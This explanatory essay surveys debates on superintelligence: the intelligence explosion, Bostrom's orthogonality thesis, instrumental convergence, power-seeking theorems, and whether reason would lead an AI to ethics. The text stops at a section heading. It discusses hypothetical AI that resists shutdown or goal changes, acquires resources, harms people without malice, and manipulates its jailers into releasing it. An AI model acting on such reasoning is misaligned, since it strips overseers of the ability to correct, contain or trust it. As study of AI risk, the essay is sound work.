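# Superintelligence without Empathy or Ethics, and the Case for and against an Intelligence Explosion

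## What is being asked, and where the questions came from

Superintelligence usually means a system that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual domain. No such system exists, though AI programs already outperform people at many individual tasks. Philosophers and computer scientists have considered two questions about superintelligence for decades. Could a mind far more capable than ours lack any concern for us? And could it develop over months instead of generations because AI systems had taken over the work of improving AI?

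Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much ability they require. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, give a more concrete definition: a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they cannot build a superintelligence themselves. Both definitions require broad ability, so a program that is superhuman only at the board game Go does not qualify. Neither requires the machine to be conscious, wise or good. This matters for the first question, because including good values in the meaning of "intelligence"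 would answer it by definition.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

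Writers who quote the passage tend to leave out that proviso. Chalmers does, and so does the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The proviso matters because Good gave a reason to expect the machine's ability to grow but no reason to expect it to be docile. Even so, his paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date. His guess in the abstract that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better now, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

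Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its popular name, the Singularity. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, describes it as the point at which technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and our existing models of the future stop working. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

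Vinge quoted Good's proviso but put no faith in it. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that locking it up wouldn't help, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its jailers would have what amounts to years to think up "helpful advice" that incidentally leads to its release. Vinge also recalled a rule Good had proposed, that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He called the idea wonderful but found it hard to say what the superior party would gain by following it.

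The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a firmer date. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The book places this around 2045. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the date appears to rest largely on extrapolating the growth of computer hardware and on a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. Kurzweil kept the same date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) and in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the university's school of humanities (MIT SHASS) described in *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

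Kurzweil disagrees with Good and Vinge about who becomes superintelligent. He forecasts that people will merge with machines, through tiny devices that link the brain to remote computers, and that technology will come to encompass the brain's "emotional and moral intelligence" as well as its problem-solving. Someone who accepts this forecast has little reason to ask whether the machines will care about us, because by 2045 people and machines would no longer be clearly separate.

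*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), made that question central again by arguing that an agent's intelligence puts hardly any limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pointed out that even a space alien would presumably have evolved, and so might share our interest in food, injury or offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

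### Three loosely used terms

Writers on this subject use "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "Singularity" loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an introduction for the Future of Life Institute, uses the last two terms for the same event, machines overtaking human intelligence. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) separates all three terms. It calls recursive self-improvement the mechanism, the intelligence explosion the process that mechanism drives, and the Singularity the supposed end state. These distinctions are sensible, but each term still covers a range of things.

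Recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, means that AI systems help design better AI systems, which then contribute more. Ord deliberately uses this sense to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, it has already begun. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most new code at AI companies. For Zhang and colleagues, the strong form requires a system to improve its own capacity to improve, and they find that no system in use has convincingly done so. The two claims are compatible because they use different definitions. The broad sense is more useful because it leaves open how far the process goes.

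Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its speed, as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that squeezes years of advances into months or less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, identifies a software-driven explosion by its feedback loop, which must be strong enough to accelerate progress even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute (the hardware and processing that developers use to train, test and run AI systems) stay fixed. A loop could meet Tadepalli's condition and still accelerate progress too gently to squeeze years of advances into months.

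"Singularity" is the slipperiest of the three. Chalmers sorts its uses into a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a moderate one (Good's explosion) and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense sounds absurd until one sees the arithmetic. Chalmers quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that machines as able as humans take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the following two take six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

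2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the speed passes every finite number before the fourth year ends. Growth whose mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular growth. Under ordinary exponential growth, a quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous but is still finite at any given date.

Hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite. Chalmers notes that physics forbids it, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it will literally happen. The usual view is that the model stops matching reality before the date when it predicts infinite growth. Kurzweil calls the term "Singularity" a metaphor, and wrote in 2005 that growth rates would stay finite while looking almost vertical. Genewein and colleagues add that people now use the word for any rapid takeoff, including kinds of growth that never become infinite.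 Showing that infinite growth is impossible therefore refutes very few people. Drawing a curve that rises to a vertical line also shows little, unless there is some reason to think the curve will stay accurate for long enough to matter.

### Caring, understanding and doing right

The first question needs care too, because "lacking concern for us" could mean several things. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another being feels or thinks. A salesperson in an electronics shop might use it to recognize that a customer is anxious about money, then play on the customer's fear of a repair bill to sell an overpriced warranty. *Affective empathy* is being moved by what another being feels, as when the customer's worry makes the salesperson uneasy too. Telling the customer that the warranty is a bad deal is a matter of *ethics*, and a salesperson with a sense of fairness might do it without feeling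 anything in particular. Feeling can also conflict with fairness, as when the salesperson takes pity on this customer and quietly overcharges the next one to make up the difference.

A superintelligence would almost certainly be good at understanding people, because that is an intellectual skill and a machine that lacked it would not meet the definition. It is unclear whether anything in such a machine would play the role that affective empathy and ethical principles play in a decent person. A machine's skill at naming your feelings is poor evidence that it cares about them, since a warranty salesperson can also read a customer's feelings without caring about them.

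### How developers make a language model

Most of the relevant experiments use language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, an algorithm adjusts these numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next in vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting network can continue a love letter or a ransom note, because it has learned from many examples of both.

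Developers then train the model on feedback and rewards. People, or other AI models, rate its answers, and the algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to make highly rated answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often mark the answers. Chan and colleagues describe models generating their own attempts and learning from whether they succeed.

Developers choose a model's training texts, raters and rewards, then test the result, but they don't enter a goal that the finished model is bound to pursue. Researchers call it *misalignment* when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is hard to test for because good behaviour can have more than one cause. A model may give a kind answer because training instilled something like a stable concern for people, or because kind answers scored well in training situations that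 resembled the test.

The second question depends on how AI research is done. Much of it consists of proposing a change, such as to the training data or the learning algorithm, writing the code, running an experiment, and working out from the results whether the change is worth trying at larger scale. Researchers usually begin with small models, because a full training run at the leading companies can take three months or more and experiments have to share limited compute. Chan and colleagues separate advances in hardware from advances in software, which include better data, algorithms and code. Hardware improvements generally take years because they depend on factories and construction, while a better AI system can be put to work on the next one almost immediately. The recent debate is therefore mostly about software.

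### Why the two questions belong together

Developers find misalignment largely by looking for it, which takes time. If testers need six months to find a flaw and a new generation of AI systems appears every two years, developers can fix the flaw before the next generation ships. But if a new generation appears every month and each helps build its successor, the flaw will have passed through six generations by the time anyone notices. An indifferent superintelligence would be dangerous however quickly it arrived, but a fast arrival would leave much less time to detect the indifference beforehand.

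Ord gives several reasons to think that faster self-improvement favours risk over safety. It would probably speed up the development of new abilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between released models would also deprive everyone of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. And one misaligned system, put to work on its successors, could deliberately corrupt all of them. Chan and colleagues share that last worry, and add that people who take less part in the research may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. But they also note that AI could speed up safety research, and that defences might keep pace in largely digital fields such as computer security. It is hard to know in advance whether safety research would speed up in time, and Ord's argument requires only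 that it speed up less than the development of new abilities.

Still, either claim could be true without the other. AI might improve steadily for forty years, and the resulting system might care nothing for people. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that smarter-than-human AI could threaten humanity's existence whether or not it emerges from rapid self-improvement. A burst of improvement might also produce machines that do care about people. If intelligence brought good values with it, a faster explosion would produce those values sooner. The two claims also need different evidence, since measuring how fast a system writes code doesn't reveal what it values.

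Good values in the machines would not make an intelligence explosion entirely safe, either. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use one to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Machines with no hostility towards anyone could make this possible just by following orders.

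## The argument that intelligence and goals are independent

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He thinks we have no right to assume, as many people do, that a very intelligent being would also be wise, or would at least want something more serious than paperclips. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows how intelligent a mind is and the other shows what it wants, its position on one doesn't determine its position on the other. "More or less" allows for some exceptions. A highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system couldn't store a very complicated goal.

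By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Many philosophers would require more than this. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of someone who wants above all to count every blade of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational, while an economist would ask only whether the person goes about the counting sensibly. Bostrom's notion is close to the economist's. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

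This thin definition picks out the abilities that would make a machine powerful, even though it may seem to make the thesis true by stipulation. If a machine could out-plan every government and company, it would be no weaker if we refused to call it "truly intelligent" because its aims were silly.

The thesis has a precedent in David Hume's eighteenth-century view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. Knowing that a shop closes at six makes you leave the house only if you want something from the shop. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects the thesis with Hume's description of reason as the slave of the passions. If Hume was right, learning more facts would never by itself give a machine a new final goal. Bostrom welcomes this support, but his case doesn't depend on it. He replies that even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a machine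 might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might plan very well without ever acquiring them. Philosophers who think that reason leads to ethics would dispute both replies.

### One planner, two goals

Suppose a delivery company uses a planning program that predicts the result of each available plan, scores each result, and picks the plan with the highest score. The scoring formula is the program's goal. This week the program has three plans to choose from.

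| Plan | Parcels delivered | People injured | Score if only parcels count | Score if each injury cancels 500 parcels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive slowly | 800 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Drive normally | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Drive fast | 1,300 | 6 | 1,300 | −1,700 |

The program picks fast driving with the parcels-only formula and slow driving with the formula that penalises injuries. Its predictions are the same in both cases. With the parcels-only formula, it still predicts the six injuries, but they don't affect its score.

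A cleverer program finds two more plans. Driving on the pavements delivers 1,500 parcels and injures ten people, while putting lockers on street corners delivers 1,100 and injures nobody. The pavement plan scores highest on the parcels-only formula, with 1,500 points. The locker plan scores highest on the formula that penalises injuries, with 1,100 points against −3,500 for the pavement plan. Each version of the program scores higher than before on its own formula, and the difference in injuries between them has grown from six to ten.

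The example favours the thesis because the goal sits in a separate formula that anyone can swap. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, grants that the thesis is trivially true of machines with this design. Neural networks and people don't have this design, so a serious defence of the thesis must also cover minds whose goals nobody can locate and replace.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first narrows the thesis to exclude goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He then argues in stages that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal, beginning with agents that exist only in theory.

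The best known of these is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it has observed so far, and gives simpler programs more weight. It uses these programs to predict the results of each course of action, and takes the course with the highest expected reward. The reward is a number supplied from outside, and AIXI would pursue it in the same way whether it was given for curing patients or for making paperclips. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but a sufficiently enormous one could run cut-down versions of it.

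To extend the argument from theoretical agents to physical machines, Armstrong imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a machine that could run in our universe and would pursue some goal G. If the agent can do it, a capable machine with goal G is physically possible, even though the agent itself isn't. Anyone who denies this has to believe that for some G no such design exists. A whole society that worked on the problem for a million years would then fail, and so would every course of training and every path of evolution. Armstrong calls these extraordinarily strong claims, though he admits they are really a single claim, because all the failures follow from the absence of a design. Still, it is hard to think of an obstacle that would rule out a machine with a paperclip goal but not one with a hospital goal.

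Armstrong also argues that people could probably build such machines. If we can build human-level AI at all, he says, we can probably give it any goal that some human being has had, and humans have included saints, serial killers and people who enjoyed public executions. He extends this range by pointing out that a person threatened with a gun will put real ingenuity into filing papers or walking dogs, without becoming any less intelligent. A machine could work the same way, with a simple component that checks progress towards G and punishes a cleverer component when progress is poor. This stage of the argument is more speculative, since it assumes that builders have a good deal of control over what they build.

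Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence, because the process that produces one might steer it towards certain goals. If every superintelligence ended up wanting the same few things, builders who wanted G would have to fail every time, even if they had been warned about the drift and did all they could to prevent it.

He also makes an argument about Oracles, his term for superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. If a human-level AI with goal G always consulted an Oracle about which action would best achieve G, and followed its answers, the two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. To reject this argument, one would have to claim that nobody could build an Oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

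This is probably the best argument in the paper, because it doesn't require anyone to put a goal inside the superintelligent part. Armstrong writes that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines we could build but don't prove it, and that they are weaker against the milder view that some kinds of goal would be impossible.

### Possible, likely and actual

A shuffled pack of cards can come out in perfect order. This is extremely unlikely if the shuffle is fair, but it may happen every time if the dealer is crooked, so you have to know something about the dealer to know what to expect.

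The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. To call an indifferent superintelligence likely, one would need some idea of how often the ways of building AI lead to each kind of goal. One would also have to examine machines trained with present methods before saying that those methods produce indifferent ones. Armstrong makes a similar point about AI designers, who will aim at a narrow range of goals using particular methods. For them, he writes, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

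Bostrom writes that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That is plausible if programmers have to specify the goal in code, since "calculate pi" is easier to code than "be kind". It is much less obvious for language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task seems more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to have any of the other desires it might have had.

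In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tried a version of this on the language model GPT-4o. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. The exchange is good evidence that such a model can infer the unstated limits of an instruction, which the machines in older thought experiments could not, but weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do given a real opportunity. Experiments that put models in tempting situations are more informative about that.

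*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a reasonable point about animals, but it doesn't show that a mind with some other origin is impossible. The values that come with evolved intelligence also aren't necessarily kind. A spider's skills, for example, serve its own needs by helping it catch and kill flies.

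Another question is whether an agent's goals last. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a weak version of the thesis from a strong one, and offers counterexamples to the strong version that depend on the agent's surroundings. In an example from the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, an agent might adopt the goal of always honouring contracts because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. So some goals may be unstable in a world with many other agents. Armstrong's version of the thesis is compatible with this, because he claims only that agents with a given goal can exist and makes no claim about how their goals would change.

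### Danger without malice

Bostrom argues that even a machine that cares only about the digits of pi could be dangerous, because agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. He calls this instrumental convergence and lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

The pi machine could calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire them, along with the energy and materials to build more. It would calculate fewer digits if someone switched it off or gave it a new goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. People might do either, and they also occupy land and use electricity that the machine could use, so it could have a reason to harm them without hating them. Bostrom thinks it might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most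 digits, then destroy them once it expected that to produce more.

Giving a machine a modest goal may not do much to limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if using the extra resources has no downside for the machine and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

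He allows for exceptions. Expansion may take too many resources if an agent has equally powerful competitors, and an agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence of its own. His argument is strongest for the first superintelligence, which might have no serious rivals.

### From useful to likely

Gallow's main objection is that Bostrom assumes too quickly that an agent would try to get whatever would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

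He then tests the convergence claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about its desires, so that no outcome is more likely than any other to satisfy them. He proves that, in a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them is "acquire resources".

Sia's choices do show some biases, including one towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change its desires so that it will choose *a*. There are three possible endings: keep and get *a*, keep and get *b*, or change and get *a*. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia will keep its desires two times out of three. For a similar reason, Sia tends to prefer actions that lead to more choices later. If it is offered five prizes, one a day,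 and the game ends when it takes one, it will take the first only if that is its favourite, which happens one time in five. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance.

These biases fall well short of a drive to conquer the world. A preference for more choices isn't the same as a preference for staying alive. It can favour playing Russian roulette if the safe option ends the game and surviving the round brings another choice. A bias can also make an outcome more likely while leaving it unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

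Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, challenge the idea that agents will want to keep their goals, the item on Bostrom's list that fares best in Gallow's analysis. They argue that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to its goals, because it no longer has that goal. That may be right about what rationality requires, but it is less reassuring as a prediction of what an agent will do. A planner like the delivery program would use its current formula to score a plan to change that formula, and the score would usually be low.

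Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power is useful for many goals from the stronger claim that many agents would pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money is useful for nearly everything he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to self-preservation, which may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. For example, a machine that wanted both to calculate pi and to obey its operators would have a reason to let them switch it off.

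This is a fair objection to the claim that *all* intelligent agents would seize power. It does less to show that an indifferent superintelligence would be safe, because such a machine would lack the scruples that keep Thorstad out of the bank, just as the parcels-only program has no other values to weigh against parcels.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which many people cite as proof that AI will seek power. In their model, shutdown is a single state that leads to no others, while staying on leads to many states. Staying on is the better choice under most of the possible ways to distribute the same rewards among the states. Thorstad replies by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting method implies that most agents would go there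 and stay. We could then make a dangerous machine harmless by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that counting arrangements of rewards doesn't show how probable each one is, so it's a mistake to treat them as equally likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with them.

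### The case for near-absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the convergence claim. He measures an agent's power by which outcomes it can bring about and with what probabilities. If one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra power improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

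Tarsney reaches a stronger result than Gallow partly because he assumes that agents care only about final outcomes. Gallow's agent, Sia, may also care about how it reaches them, and so might dislike interrupting its calculations to conquer anything. A machine could have either kind of goal.

Tarsney also proves that his result has limits, because it is not always clear which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the rest at 1/6. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the other three should choose the first option, which guarantees it a good outcome, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. But if the agent wants just one outcome, it should choose the second option,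 which raises that outcome's chance to 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't predict which option an agent would choose without knowing what it wants.

The uncertainty matters much less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal. Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless they would have to give up a great deal to pursue it or their prospects are already very good. In a world of many competing powers, trying to take control is risky, and convergence may be of little use in predicting what agents will do. Much therefore depends on whether one system could get far ahead of everyone else, which is more plausible if AI improves very suddenly. Tarsney does not defend the orthogonality thesis or the assumption that real machines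 would have anything like random goals. He leaves open whether their values will make them uninterested in power, or safe to trust with it.

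## The argument that reason would lead a superintelligence to ethics

Many people expect that a machine clever enough to outwit every government would also see that it is wrong to kill people for paperclips. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI will also be more moral. Armstrong aimed his defence of the orthogonality thesis mainly at philosophers who take this for granted, and wrote that it would succeed if it forced them to argue for it. The best argument available to them has three premises:

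1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.

If all three are true, a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi would come to care about something better as its intelligence grew. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He doubts that it holds, but admits that if it did, most of his case for taking paperclip machines seriously would fail.

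*Moral realism* is the claim that there are moral truths. A realist thinks that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Error theorists hold that moral statements try to describe facts that don't exist, while relativists hold that such statements are true only relative to some standpoint, such as a culture's. On either view, a superintelligence would have no universal moral truth to discover. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, warns that many versions of these theories centre on humans and may need substantial revision before they apply to machines. For example, a relativist who ties moral truth to a community's customs would have to say which community a machine belongs to.

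Even if there are moral truths, a superintelligence might not find them. It would know a great deal about prime numbers, which nobody can see or touch, so the abstractness of moral truths need not stop it. But mathematical mistakes tend to show up as contradictions or as practical failures, such as collapsed bridges. A thoroughly immoral set of values can be consistent, and someone who acts on it may get everything they want. Bostrom also suggests that understanding moral facts might take some special faculty, which a mind could lack while being superb at prediction and planning.

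### Knowing and being moved

The premise that anyone who grasps a moral truth is motivated by it is a form of *moral internalism*. Internalists think that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to return a lost wallet must have at least some motivation to return it. Externalists think she could make the same judgement without being motivated to return it.

The argument needs both realism and internalism to be true. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. In it, 65% accepted or leaned towards realism, while 41% favoured internalism and 45% externalism. If the same people answered both questions, at most 41% of them hold both views, and the share could be as low as about 6%, because 65% and 41% add up to 106%. Dung notes that realists are especially likely to be externalists,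 which pushes the figure down. The combination is less popular than either view alone, but that doesn't show it is wrong.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, though other desires may outweigh that motivation. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way, and its desire for paperclips might outweigh any moral motivation it had.

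Dung's main reply grants the strong version of internalism and argues that it still doesn't show that a superintelligence would act ethically. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound advice but feel no inclination to follow any of it. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, and say that the professor uses moral words without fully meaning them or lacks some moral concept. Her view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that anyone who studies ethics for long enough will become good. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, the internalist would conclude only that it had been insincere.

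This reply is convincing because it shows that the argument uses "grasp" in two senses. If grasping moral truths only meant being able to say reliably which acts are wrong, a superintelligence would very probably grasp them. But grasping them would guarantee good conduct only if it included caring about them. The argument looks strong because it is easy to switch from the first sense to the second when moving from discovery to motivation.

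Defenders of the argument could try to repair it by showing that high intelligence *causes* moral motivation. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If they do, it would be hard to remove a capable machine's sensitivity to ethics without damaging its other abilities. Dung answers that a machine might be able to reason morally without being motivated to act on that reasoning. This answer is a little hasty, because responding to someone's pain can include being moved by it. But we would need experiments to find out whether the two kinds of learning depend on each other.

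Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks an AI might come to share our values by discovering the same moral truths, but not if developers impose those values by force. She argues that an autonomous agent won't willingly keep norms that people have used to suppress it. This is hard to reconcile with the three-premise argument, because if grasping a moral truth motivated every agent strongly enough, it would also motivate a resentful one.

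### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Perhaps some final goals are irrational in themselves, so that a good enough reasoner would drop them even if recognizing moral truths didn't motivate it. The standard example is Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one to feel it, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit concluded that the indifference itself is irrational. Wanting to turn people into paperclips might be irrational in the same way, and if so, a fully rational superintelligence wouldn't want to do it.

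Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit is right, because his thesis is about skill at planning, which the man in Parfit's example may have in full. The example even gives Bostrom some support, because the man has no false beliefs, so learning more facts wouldn't cure him.

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that such a man would be a worse planner than he seems. He borrows a version of the case from Sharon Street, who calls the agent Hortense. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen argues that Hortense is bad at practical reasoning by Bostrom's own standard, because Bostrom says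 that intelligent agents have reason to keep their goals stable.

Petersen is probably right about Hortense. But her trouble comes from wanting different things on different days, and a paperclip machine's goal would stay the same. A demand for consistency can rule out some very odd goals without ruling out cruel ones. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's point that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, whose aim was to maximise suffering, seems possible.

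### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. They think this requires *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they accept for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, but not for general intelligence. If the two premises use the word differently, the conclusion doesn't follow.

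To illustrate the difference, Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A program that considers only moves on a Go board threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine that can have these thoughts would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it shouldn't stab people because stabbing hurts them.

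The general is an awkward example for this argument, though, because she gives up battles to win the war, and she could be brilliant at this without ever wondering whether her side deserves to win.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks that it sometimes would. But he argues that, like the delivery program, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge any new goal, such as protecting ecosystems, by its current one, and so would nearly always keep the current one. He allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the ecosystem goal, and promise to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch because switching would lead to more paperclips.

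He also answers the charge that the line is arbitrary by distinguishing between considering a thought and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject the idea because it is intelligent. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins" to a Go machine, the machine will reject the claim that killing everyone is bad when the number of wins stays the same, because in that sense the claim is false. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because it cares about Go.

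This works only if the machine already has a fixed final goal, and Häggström admits that his reasoning here is slightly circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip machine couldn't see that another goal was better and switch to it, he replied that a machine that did so couldn't have had paperclips as its final goal. That may be true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether real machines would have such fixed goals. Häggström thinks people change goals because they are confused about what they want, and that some of the people most like a paperclip machine are addicts who would rob their own mothers to buy heroin. But nobody knows whether an addict's craving would survive a vast increase in intelligence.

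Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might see what is right and lack the motivation to do it, but say that this view would need a defence. Dung's example of the unmoved professor partly provides one. Müller and Cannon also accept that they may have missed something, and that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Goals that a machine has to work out

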